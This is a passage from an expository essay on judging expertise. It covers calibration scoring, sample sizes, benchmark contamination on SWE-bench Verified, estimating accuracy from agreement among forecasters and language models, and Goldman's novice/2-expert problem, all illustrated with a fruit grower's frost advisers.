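The correction is far from exact. For the political violence study, the estimated number of independent seeds ranges from about 8 to 15, depending on how the shared causes are modeled. Even after correction, that study's experts were poorly calibrated under all of these assumptions. In simulations, weights based on corrected scores predicted new answers no better than the original weights, and often slightly worse. Calleo suggests that analysts should at least report the estimated number of independent seeds beside the actual number. This seems sensible because it takes little effort and would help readers recognize when a low score rests on one shared surprise.

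The weights can also depend heavily on a single seed question. Cooke shows this for a study with eight experts and 23 seeds, where one expert had 77% of the weight and another had the remaining 23%. Removing one seed moved the first expert's share to as little as 41% or as much as 100%, depending on the seed.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose one agent is right 80% of the time and another 70%. An assessor who doesn't know this wants a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power, and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. If each agent answers a separate random sample of questions, Miller's sample-size formula gives

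n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

questions for each agent. The first bracket contains the standard normal values for the 5% and 80% requirements, the second adds up the variance of the two agents' results on a single question, and the 0.1 is the difference to detect. Because the difference is squared, small gaps are expensive. Telling 80% from 75% takes about 1,090 questions each, while telling 90% from 60% takes about 29.

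Fewer questions are often enough if both agents answer the same ones. Questions that both get right or both get wrong then don't affect the comparison. If the better agent is the only one right on 15% of the questions, and the other is the only one right on 5%, the gap is still ten percentage points, but about 150 questions are enough. Fewer are needed because the agents find the same questions hard. If their mistakes are independent, exactly one of them is right on 38% of the questions, and the number needed returns to 290.

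An assessor testing a program can also ask it the same question several times and average the results, which removes some of the randomness in each answer. A person who remembers their first answer can't answer the question independently a second time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that averaging repeated answers can let controlled comparisons of language models detect differences several times smaller.

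As in the Classical Model, related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. DROP, a reading test for language models, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller found that the standard error on DROP was about three times as large once he allowed for this. Since a standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the test is only about as precise as one with a thousand independent questions. The problem may be widespread, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

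The grower may not need 290 forecasts from each adviser. With separate samples of 40, the gap must be about 27 points for her to have an 80% chance of detecting it. But if one adviser is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, the better one will score higher about 82% of the time and lower about 12% of the time, with ties in between. If she has to choose tonight, she should take the adviser with the better record, even though it proves little. She would need stronger evidence to ignore the other adviser altogether.

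Probability ranges contain more information than right-or-wrong answers, so the Classical Model needs fewer seed questions (those with known answers), though perhaps more than analysts have used. Cooke simulated a perfectly calibrated expert and a severely overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contained the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert got the higher calibration score in 24% of trials with five seed questions and in 14% with ten. The original advice was to use eight to ten. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 questions of interest.

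### Easy questions and missing failures

A large test can still be nearly useless if its questions are all about equally hard. Suppose the grower tests two advisers on 100 nights, 90 of which are so mild that anyone could rule out frost. On the other ten, one adviser is right eight times and the other five. Their scores of 98% and 95% look almost the same, although the second adviser did no better than a coin toss on the only nights that mattered to the grower. A test of only very hard questions also hides differences, because everyone ends up close to guessing. Hanea and Nane recommend making the seeds as diverse as possible so that differences between experts show. If the disputed question is itself hard, the assessor should also look at the hard seeds separately.

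Differences in difficulty also distort comparisons between agents who answered different questions. An adviser who forecasts only for frost hollows may be a better forecaster than one who works on open fields but have a worse record. Giving both the same questions removes this problem.

Selective reporting can make a poor forecaster look like a good one. If a hundred people each make ten yes-or-no forecasts by tossing a coin, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one gets nine or more right. If only that person advertises, a customer sees a record of 90% or better and cannot know about the other ninety-nine people. A single adviser can mislead customers in the same way by leaving out failures or by answering only easy questions.

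An assessor can prevent most of this by fixing the questions in advance and requiring an answer to every one. In his comparison of 33 studies, Cooke left out experts who had not assessed every seed question. Hanea and Nane also want analysts to publish all their questions, which some older studies did not do. Others can then check whether the analyst chose seed questions that favoured someone, but nobody can safely use those questions again.

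### Tests whose answers have leaked

Language models learn from public text, which may include the tests used to measure them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each from a real bug report in one of 12 public software projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and solves the problem if its own fix passes tests it does not have access to. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after software engineers checked the problems, and AI developers widely used it to compare their models.

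OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. To look for leaks, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question three others, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to draw out what each model had memorized, while a separate model checked that GPT-5 wasn't giving too much away. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task given only the task's ID number.

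The audit also found faults in the marking. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests rejected correct repairs, for instance because they didn't use a function name that the problem never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

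These faults made the leaks more useful. A solution to one problem could pass only if it added a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly require. GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release notes that a later version had such a setting. An equally skilled model that had never seen the notes would probably have failed. The problem was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible.

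The 59.4% applies only to the 138 hard problems, but that is still about 82 of the full 500. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Near that level, a higher score may reflect a model's prior exposure to the problems more than its programming ability. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points the leaks added, and it has a commercial interest in how people rank these models. But it published evidence against its own model as well as its competitors', and Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the test independently, also labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

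Leaked answers can easily change a ranking. If an agent can solve 60% of problems and has seen the answers to a quarter of the test, it will score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 70%, the same as an agent that can solve 70% and has seen no answers. Adding questions won't fix this, because the error margin accounts for luck in the choice of questions, not for prior knowledge of the answers. People can cheat too, so Hanea and Nane want a facilitator present, at least by video, when experts answer seed questions whose answers already exist.

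OpenAI recommends having specialists write tests privately and password-protecting any that are put online. Questions about future events are safer still, because nobody knows the answers when the agents reply.

### Waiting for the answers

Scoring experts on future events requires waiting for those events to happen. According to Cooke, the quantities of interest in most studies do not become known in time for the decision, which is why analysts use seed questions. An analyst can score an ice-sheet expert's forecasts for the next few years but not her forecast of sea level in 2100, and skill at short-term forecasts may not carry over to long-term ones.

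Even short-term records build up slowly when the events are rare. If the grower's orchard has about 20 nights each spring when frost is a real possibility, she would need more than 14 years to collect 290 forecasts. By then her adviser may have retired, or he may have changed his methods, in which case his early forecasts would not show how accurate his current methods are.

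## Estimating expertise when no answers are known

Suppose the grower buys a second orchard, in a valley where nobody has recorded temperatures. She has years of frost forecasts for the valley from three advisers, but she can't score the advisers without knowing when frost occurred. She can still count how often they agreed with each other. Under certain assumptions, those counts are enough to work out how accurate each adviser is.

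Agreement carries this information because each night has only one right answer. Two people who forecast frost by tossing coins will agree on about half the nights, and two people who are always right will agree every night. Between these extremes, someone who often agrees with well-informed people is probably well informed too.

### Accuracy from agreement rates

Suppose that frost and no frost are equally common, that each adviser is as accurate on frosty nights as on mild ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If one adviser is right with probability *p* and another with probability *q*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

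agreement rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Doubling this and subtracting one gives

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

The quantity 2p − 1 is an adviser's edge over a coin toss. It is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and negative for someone who does worse than guessing.

One agreement rate can't separate two advisers. If they agree on 74% of nights, they could be right 90% and 80% of the time, or both about 85% of the time. A third adviser solves this. Say the first and second agree on 74% of nights, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Doubling and subtracting one gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and each of these is the product of two advisers' edges. If the grower multiplies the first two products and divides by the third, the second and third advisers cancel out:

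(first adviser's edge)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

The first adviser's edge is therefore 0.8, so their accuracy is 0.9. The second adviser's edge is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and the third's is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4, so their accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7.

But 0.64 has two square roots, so the first adviser's edge could also be −0.8. The others' edges would then be −0.6 and −0.4, and the three accuracies would be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. These accuracies fit the record equally well, because three people who are usually wrong about a yes-or-no question agree with each other as often as three people who are usually right. More forecasts won't show which set is correct. The grower needs a further assumption, and assuming that any one of the three does better than a coin toss is enough.

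A single known answer would nearly settle whether the high or the low accuracies are right. Suppose she remembers one frosty night on which all three predicted frost. The chance of those predictions is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 with the high accuracies and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006 with the low ones, so they are 84 times as likely with the high accuracies.

The method also needs many forecasts. With 100 nights, the standard error of the first adviser's estimated accuracy is about eight percentage points, compared with three if she knew what had happened each night. She would need about seven times as many nights to get the same precision without the answers.

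The assumption that advisers are equally accurate on nights with and without frost matters too. If frost comes on one night in ten and two advisers always say "no frost", they agree every night and the formula rates them as perfect, although neither knows anything. If frost comes on half the nights, she can spot this bias, because a biased adviser will give one answer on more than half of them. Milder bias may do less harm. *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory*, which applies a similar model to readings of elbow X-rays, reports that its estimates held up in 1,200 simulated data sets even when the raters were biased.

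Three advisers give the grower three agreement rates for three unknown accuracies. Some set of accuracies will usually fit, so she can't tell whether her assumptions are wrong. A fourth adviser gives her six rates for four unknowns, and if no four accuracies fit all six rates reasonably well, at least one assumption has failed. But a good fit doesn't prove that the assumptions hold, because if all the advisers start from the same public forecast, their rates can fit perfectly while the calculation measures only how closely each adviser follows that forecast.

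### The Dawid-Skene method

Solving equations becomes awkward when there are many agents, some of whom skipped questions. Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method in 1979, and statisticians still use versions of it. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Guess the answer to every question, for instance by taking the majority's answer.
2. Score each agent against the guessed answers.
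3. Use the scores to calculate how probable each possible answer is, so that agents with better scores count for more.
4. Score the agents again. If an agent gave an answer that is now 80% likely to be right, count it as 0.8 of a correct answer.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the scores stop changing.

Statisticians call this kind of back-and-forth calculation expectation-maximisation, or EM. On a thousand nights, the three advisers would typically produce this record:

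| Who disagreed with the other two | Nights | Chance the majority was right, first pass | Chance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 510 | 99% | 99% |
| First adviser | 110 | 70% | 51% |
| Second adviser | 150 | 83% | 84% |
| Third adviser | 230 | 93% | 94% |

If the grower takes the majority's answer as correct, the advisers score 89%, 85% and 77%. The weaker two get too much credit because each helped choose the answers. When she uses these scores to recalculate the probabilities and scores everyone again, she gets 88%, 82% and 72%. Further rounds bring the scores to 90%, 80% and 70%, the same accuracies as before.

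In this example, the weights never overturn the majority, although the majority is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong when the best adviser disagrees with the others. The grower would be right on 90.2% of nights by following the majority and on 90% by following the best adviser. Weights estimated from agreement make more difference in a group with several poor agents.

Dawid and Skene's full version estimates how often each agent gives each possible answer when a particular answer is true, so it doesn't have to assume that errors are symmetric. A doctor who often misses a disease but seldom raises a false alarm gets a separate rate for each kind of error. This takes more data, because the number of quantities to estimate grows with the square of the number of possible answers.

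### Starting from the wrong guess

Repeating the steps doesn't settle which agents are good and which are bad. If the grower had started by assuming that the minority was right, the same calculation would have led her to 10%, 20% and 30%.

With three or more possible answers, the ambiguity can disappear. Agents who get a yes-or-no question wrong all give the same answer, but on a four-option question their mistakes can spread over three wrong answers while the correct answers still match. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that the pattern of answers then determines every agent's accuracy, even if all the agents do worse than chance. The proof requires independent agents, mistakes that fall evenly on the wrong options, and at least three agents whose accuracy differs from chance.

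In practice, mistakes tend to cluster on tempting options, and the calculation can still go badly wrong. Rozza and colleagues applied the method to nine small language models on ten random halves of a set of test questions, using one answer per model. When they started by assuming that every model was right 60% of the time, the weighted answers were correct on 71% to 75% of the questions. When they started with 30%, the best models were rated as very poor each time, and only 8% to 9% of the weighted answers were correct. The bad solution had the higher likelihood, the usual statistical measure of fit, so an analyst who tried several starting points and kept the best fit would have chosen it.

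They suggest checking how often the final answers match the most common answer. One version of the method failed in this way for 58 of the 84 possible groups of three models. On one of the random halves, the final answers in the failed groups matched the most common answer on 17% of questions on average, compared with 67% in the other groups. Flagging groups below 40% would have caught 54 of the 58 failures, with two false alarms. The check is sensible, but it works only if the most common answer is usually right. The grower needed the same kind of assumption to choose between her two square roots.

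### A test on nine language models

The models in the experiment had up to three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, which is tiny by current standards. The test had 1,560 questions:

- 600 from ARC-Challenge, a school science test.
- 600 from HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage.
- 240 from MMLU, a collection of exam questions.
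- 120 from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

Rozza and colleagues took eight answers from each model on each question. If a model chose B five times and C three times, it gave five eighths of its vote to B and three eighths to C. The researchers estimated one overall accuracy per model from the pattern of answers on half the questions, turned the accuracies into log-odds weights, and tested the weights on the other half.

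| Method | Uses known answers? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, one answer per model | No | 63.0% |
| Equal-weight pool of the eight-answer votes | No | 71.4% |
| Best single model | To choose the model | 75.0% |
| Weights fitted to known answers | Yes | 76.2% |
| Weights estimated from agreement | No | 76.9% |

A simple majority did much worse than the best model because several of the nine models were little better than guessing. The worst was right 24% of the time on questions that mostly had four options. Splitting each model's vote recovered 8.4 points, and weighting the models recovered another 5.5. Most of the benefit came on questions where at least one model gave the right answer but it wasn't the clear favourite. The estimated weights got 56% of these right, compared with 6% for majority voting.

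Weights estimated without known answers beat weights fitted to them, partly because the researchers estimated the label-free weights from all eight answers but the fitted weights from only one. When they used all eight for both, the fitted weights reached 76.6%. The 95% interval for the original gap, which allows for chance in which questions were in the test and in each half, ran from −0.6 to +2.0 points. So the experiment found no advantage from known answers, but it doesn't show that the two methods are equally good.

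The gain over the best single model also came mostly from one subject. That model solved only 57.5% of the arithmetic problems, 20 points less than the weighted group, while another model solved 74.2%. On the science and continuation questions, which made up more than three quarters of the test, the group and the best model scored about the same. The group also needed much more compute, because it activated an average of 22 billion parameters per question.

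The calculated probabilities were far too high. The average confidence in the chosen answer was 0.991, which implies about one mistake in 110 questions, but only 76.9% of the answers were right. One cause is that the calculation treated a model's eight answers as eight separate pieces of evidence. Counting them as one piece lowered the average confidence to 0.917, which is still much too high. The grower could use such a method to choose between "frost" and "no frost", but she would take far too many risks if she used its probabilities to decide whether to run the heaters.

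When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Rozza and colleagues tried to correct for this by adding a "lure" to the calculation, meaning a tempting wrong answer that could attract several models at once. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points when they assumed that related models shared a lure, and by 0.4 when they assumed that all nine did. Since the models did share mistakes, the correction probably failed because lures were the wrong way to describe those mistakes, or because the answers alone weren't enough to identify which popular answers were lures.

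### The surprisingly popular answer

These methods need many questions and start from the assumption that popular answers are usually right. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that works on one question and can select a minority answer. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

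One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city in that state. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect most people to get it wrong. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Both groups therefore predict a high share of "yes" votes. The actual share is lower, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

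Prelec and colleagues use two imaginary questions to prove that asking people how confident they are is not enough. The respondents are ideal reasoners who know how likely people are to say yes if the right answer is yes, and how likely if it is no.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
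| Share of yes votes predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes votes predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical for the two questions, so any rule that uses only those must give the same answer to both and get one wrong. But the predictions differ, and the 67% yes vote is lower than the 81% predicted for Philadelphia and higher than the 42% predicted for Columbia.

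The researchers tested the method on 490 items. They asked three groups, made up mostly of students, about state capitals, 39 people recruited online about general knowledge, and 25 dermatologists whether photographed skin lesions were malignant. They also asked art professionals and students without art training to guess the prices of 90 artworks. Across all items, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 items for which people also gave their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

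The art experiment shows how a majority can do worse than its members. People know that expensive artworks are rare, so most guess low when they don't recognise a piece. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each professional had already allowed for this rarity, and voting counted it again for each person. Under the surprisingly popular rule, a work needed only about a quarter of the votes to count as expensive, which removed the bias.

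The size of the improvement depends on the questions. Errors fell by 48% on the state capitals, where every item asked whether the state's largest city was its capital. This format suits the method very well because everyone gets the same misleading clue and a few people know better. On general knowledge, errors fell by only 14%, partly because most people predicted close to an even split, so their predictions added little information. The method can't help if nobody has the relevant evidence, and someone who wants an answer to win can predict a dishonestly low vote for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying people for honest answers and accurate predictions.

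### Why the method fails for some groups of models

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, found that the surprisingly popular rule does worse than majority voting in their setting. They calculated the predictions the rule uses from language models' answers to a whole set of questions, for example from how often one model chooses A when another does, rather than asking the models to predict each other's answers.

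Suppose each question has two options, two models are always right, and two others guess at random. On a quarter of the questions, both guessers are wrong and the vote is tied at two each. The two perfect models have always agreed in the past, so an analyst can predict either one's answer from the other's. Averaging what each model's answer implies about the others, the analyst would expect 2.33 votes for the right answer and 1.67 for the wrong one. The surprisingly popular rule selects the answer that gets more votes than expected, so here it selects the wrong one. The rule is right on 75% of questions, compared with 87.5% for majority voting with ties broken at random.

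The rule discounts the agreement between the two good models, which is the best evidence of their skill. Ai and colleagues therefore reverse the calculation with "inverse surprising popularity", which compares the vote with what the analyst would have expected if each model had given a different answer. In the tied case, the expected vote is 1.67 for the right answer and 2.33 for the wrong one, so the right answer does better than expected and wins. The inverse rule is then right on every question. Ai and colleagues prove that if the models are independent and no worse than chance, the correct answer's average lead is at least as large under the inverse rule as under majority voting, and at least as large under majority voting as under the original rule.

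They explain the failure by saying that language models are more capable than human crowds and have fewer shared biases for the original rule to correct. I think the source of the predictions matters more. The people who knew about Harrisburg predicted that this particular question would fool others, but an average over many questions doesn't show which ones will fool people. The result therefore doesn't count against asking people, or models, for predictions about the question at hand.

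Ai and colleagues also describe two ways to estimate each model's accuracy without knowing the correct answers. One finds the accuracies that best match how often the models agree, much as the grower did with her three advisers. The other treats the inverse rule's choices as correct and scores the models against them. Both methods then use log-odds weights. They had identical accuracy on the three tests below when applied to four models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

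| | Choosing the better of two AI responses | MMLU exam questions | Predicting who will leave a maternal health programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| Inverse surprising popularity | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| Weights from estimated accuracy | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |

The improvements over majority voting are consistent but small, at 0.5 to 1.5 points, and on the exam questions the best single model beat every combination. Ai and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because identifying the best model requires known answers. But if an analyst can estimate the models' accuracies from their agreement, the analyst can also guess which model is best and follow it.

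Agreement may be better for ranking models than for measuring their skill. When Rozza and colleagues applied both of these estimates to their own nine models, the estimated order almost matched the true one (rank correlation 0.97). But both estimates were too high for every model, by an average of 14 percentage points for the method that matches agreement rates and 10 for the other. Shared mistakes would produce this error, because the formulas count them as evidence of skill.

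Weighting the models' votes also corrects only some of the errors that several models share. Ai and colleagues selected 13,886 exam questions on which at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong answer. Majority voting got 17% of these right, and weighted voting with the estimated weights got 25%.

### Consistency as a sign of skill

The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index needs only one agent's judgements, so it can be used when there is nobody to compare the agent with, or when the other agents are no more trustworthy. *Expertise-based ranking of experts* describes it as the ratio of discrimination (giving different judgements of different things) to inconsistency (giving different judgements of the same thing on different occasions). David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed the index in 2003 for work such as grading, where there may be no agreed right answer.

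Suppose the grower wants to hire someone to grade apples out of ten. She has three candidates grade the same four apples twice, without telling them that the apples are the same.

| | First grader | Second grader | Third grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A | 8, 9 | 7, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Apple B | 6, 6 | 6, 7 | 4, 4 |
| Apple C | 4, 3 | 5, 3 | 6, 7 |
| Apple D | 2, 2 | 2, 4 | 8, 8 |
| Discrimination | 16.3 | 4.8 | 16.3 |
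| Inconsistency | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Index | 65 | 2.1 | 65 |

To measure discrimination, she takes each apple's average grade, squares its distance from the grader's overall average, adds up the squares, multiplies by two because there were two rounds, and divides by three, one less than the number of apples. To measure inconsistency, she squares each grade's distance from that apple's average, adds up the squares and divides by four. (Statisticians will recognise the ratio as the F-ratio from analysis of variance.)

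The first grader has a far higher index than the second, which seems right, since the second gave the same apple a 7 and then a 4. But the third grader's scores are ten minus the first grader's, and they produce the same index. If A is the best apple and D the worst, the third grader has the order exactly backwards, yet has an index thirty times as high as the second grader, who has it roughly right. Someone who graded apples purely by size would also get a very high index, even if size had nothing to do with quality. We should therefore expect an expert to have a high index, but a high index doesn't show that someone is an expert.

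The index measures some skill when people are trying to hit the same target. In one experiment, 12 experienced golfers each made 42 putts from different distances. Researchers calculated the index from how far each ball rolled, without using the target's position, and the golfers' ranking on it had a correlation of 0.68 with their ranking for accuracy. Among 20 students doing mental arithmetic, the correlation was 0.46.

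Agreement with the group was a better guide in the golf experiment. When the researchers ranked the golfers by how close their putts came to the group's average distance, the correlation with accuracy rose to 0.89. That would make sense if the golfers missed in different directions, so that their average landed near the target. But if all three apple graders had learned the same backwards scale, they would have scored highly on both measures.

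## Judging expertise from credentials, reputation and argument

Suppose a row of the grower's trees begins to die. One plant pathologist blames a fungus in the soil and tells her to pull out the row before it spreads. Another blames the cold winter and tells her to wait. The grower has no record of their past diagnoses to score, and she can't find a pattern of agreement in a single case.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the "novice/2-expert problem". His novice either has no opinion on the subject or doesn't trust her own enough to judge the experts by it, and she can't become an expert before she has to decide. Scientists who rate each other are better off because they can start from their own opinions. The philosopher Philip Kitcher describes how a scientist compares a colleague's opinions with his own, then relies on colleagues he has come to trust when he rates people whose work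 he doesn't know.

Goldman describes five kinds of evidence a novice might have for deciding which of two disagreeing experts to trust: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, ratings by people qualified to judge experts, signs of bias, and past successes.

### Arguments she cannot check

The grower would have what Goldman calls direct justification if she could confirm an expert's premises and see that they support his conclusion. She rarely can, because most of the premises are "esoteric", meaning that she has no way to find out whether they are true. For example, she can't check whether a sample from the roots grew a certain fungus. An "exoteric" premise is one she can check, such as the claim that the dying trees stand in the wettest part of the orchard. Even if she understands all the evidence, she may not be able to tell how strongly it supports the diagnosis,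 and the other expert will usually dispute that too.

She can also judge indirectly from how the debate goes. Suppose the first pathologist answers every point the second raises, while the second never answers the first. Goldman thinks she may reasonably, though not conclusively, infer that the first knows more, even if she can't assess any of the answers. Speed and fluency are weaker signs, since coaching can produce both. The legal scholar Scott Brewer warns that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay a lot for it, as they do in adversarial trials.

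Counting unanswered points has a similar weakness, because an expert who is willing to make up objections can always add more, and a careful opponent may admit that he has no reply. The grower will often learn more from the exoteric statements, which she can check herself. If the first pathologist says that all the dying trees stand in wet ground and she finds half of them on a dry slope, she knows he has made a mistake. He could be right about the ground, however, and still be wrong about the fungus.

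### Credentials and colleagues' opinions

The grower can infer from a degree or licence that people in the field examined the pathologist and were satisfied. Goldman assumes they checked whether the pathologist had mastered the methods they consider fundamental and knew, or at least believed, what they consider the basic facts. A credential is therefore a form of agreement among experts, and it is only as reliable as the field's own knowledge. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who in a 1994 critique of the mental health profession questioned its members' expertise despite their many credentials.

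Credentials also give little help in deciding between two qualified people who disagree. Goldman distinguishes two senses of "expert". An expert in the weak sense knows the evidence and leading researchers' opinions of it. An expert in the strong sense also has largely true beliefs about the main questions. Two pathologists who disagree about a diagnosis may hold the same degree and both be experts in the weak sense, but they can't both be right.

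The grower could ask more pathologists and side with the majority, but this helps only if they formed their opinions at least partly independently. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion, however many followers he has.

Colleagues have seen an expert's work since the examinations, but their ratings can still be a poor guide to performance. In 2011, Mark Burgman and colleagues asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts were consistent in how they regarded each other, but their rankings poorly matched the results. People can agree about a colleague's standing because they have all seen the same titles and publications.

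Giving more weight to the reviewers a panel chair considers most competent helps only if she identifies them reliably enough. Suppose three reviewers judge whether a paper is sound, and their mistakes are independent. One is right 90% of the time and the other two 70%. A majority vote is right 86.8% of the time. If the chair follows only the best reviewer, she gains 3.2 percentage points over the vote, but if she follows only one of the other two, she loses 16.8. She therefore has to identify the best reviewer 84% of the time to match the vote. If that reviewer were right 95% of the time, she would still have to succeed 76% of the time. A chair who relies on reputation may well fall short of that, and then she would do better to count the votes equally.

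### Interests and biases

Goldman thinks a novice with nothing else to go on should trust an expert who has no reason to mislead her over one who does. An expert with such a reason may still be sincere. For example, a witness whom defendants regularly hire has a financial interest in giving strong testimony, because her reputation depends on it, and that interest can affect what she believes.

Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues examined published reports on new cancer drugs. They found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

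Of every 100 company-sponsored reports, 95 avoided an unfavourable conclusion. If the two groups studied equally good drugs, and nonprofits would also have criticised every drug the company-sponsored reports criticised, then nonprofits would have reached an unfavourable conclusion in 33 of those 95 cases, or about 35%. A reader should discount the favourable reports but take the unfavourable ones seriously, because the companies had no reason to want them. The gap between the two groups may exaggerate the bias, though, if companies mostly pay for studies of drugs they expect to do well.

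A novice can often find out who pays an expert more easily than anything else about them. This helps less if both sides have something to gain, for example if one pathologist sells young trees and the other works for the grower's insurer. It hardly helps at all if a whole field shares a bias. Researchers who compete with other fields for money may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence, and then any colleague a novice asks for a second opinion has the same reason to exaggerate.

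### Experience and confidence

Long experience makes people skilled at some kinds of work and not at others. In 1992 James Shanteau reviewed research on many professions and found that weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters had performed well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists had performed poorly. Those who did well tended to have repetitive tasks, more predictable problems and feedback on their decisions. Many of those who did poorly had to predict what people would do.

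In 2009, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that expert intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. The two came from opposite starting points, since Kahneman was known for his research on errors of intuition and Klein for studying how firefighters and other professionals use intuition well.

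A frost forecaster meets both conditions, since he finds out by morning whether he was right, but a plant pathologist may not. If the grower pulls out the row, nobody will learn whether the trees would have recovered, and if she waits, the pathologist may never hear what happened. She could therefore ask him how many similar cases he has followed to the end, rather than how many years he has practised. From his answer she could tell whether he has had the chance to learn, but not whether he did.

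Kahneman and Klein also concluded that people's confidence in their intuitions is not a reliable guide to whether they are right. Most experts' poor scores on Cooke's calibration test support this conclusion. A listener who hears someone often can learn how often that person is right when they say they are certain, especially if they sometimes say they are less certain. The grower has heard each pathologist only once, so he or she can't judge their certainty this way.

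### Track records that a novice can read

Goldman thinks that past successes may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. He argues that novices can check a record without already knowing the answers, because a statement can be esoteric (only experts can assess it) at one time and exoteric (anyone can) at another. Most people today can't say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, outsiders can conclude that she knows something they don't, even if they never learn how she does it.

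Repairs and medical treatments provide the same kind of evidence. A driver who couldn't have fixed the car can tell that it now runs. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are very many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one medicine that works from tens of thousands or engineers find a series of steps that lands a spacecraft on the moon. Goldman adds that a treatment is evidence of expertise only if the system recovers faster than it would have without it. The grower could ask neighbours who followed a pathologist's advice whether their trees recovered, but she would also need to know how often untreated trees recover.

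Trust can then spread from a few verified experts to the people they train and the people they vouch for. This gives credentials a firmer basis than agreement among certifiers. But Goldman acknowledges that some experts are worse than others at passing on their skills, or less strict about whom they certify. Building trust this way also takes time, which a juror hearing two expert witnesses in a civil trial doesn't have.

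### When only an expert can recognise an expert

In some subjects, outsiders can never check an expert's claims for themselves. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argued in 2020 that there are "cognitive islands", subjects in which it takes expertise to evaluate an expert. A subject is an island if outsiders have no test for expertise in it and it has no link to another subject where they do have one. Moral and aesthetic judgement are the most likely examples.

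Some philosophers have concluded that expert advice is useless on such an island, because anyone who needs it can't identify the experts. Nguyen thinks this goes too far, since people start with some ability of their own. But he warns of a "runaway echo chamber", in which people with poor judgement choose bad experts, who then make their judgement worse.

The formula for agreement rates shows how both outcomes are possible. Suppose that yes-or-no moral questions have right answers and that everyone's mistakes are independent. A novice compares two advisers, one right on 90% of the questions and the other on 30%, and picks the one she agrees with more often.

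| Novice's own accuracy | Agreement with the 90% adviser | Agreement with the 30% adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 46% |
| 40% | 42% | 54% |
| 30% | 34% | 58% |

A novice who is right 60% of the time will tend to choose the good adviser, but she would need about 350 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two advisers. A novice who is right 40% of the time will tend to choose the bad adviser, and asking more questions makes her more confident in that choice. If she adopts the bad adviser's opinions, her accuracy falls to 30%. The next time she compares two advisers like these, the bad one will agree with her more often than the good one by 24 percentage points, up from 12.

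She cannot tell from the agreement rates which of these novices she is. On a true island, nobody has an undisputed answer, such as the grower's one remembered frost, to settle the matter.

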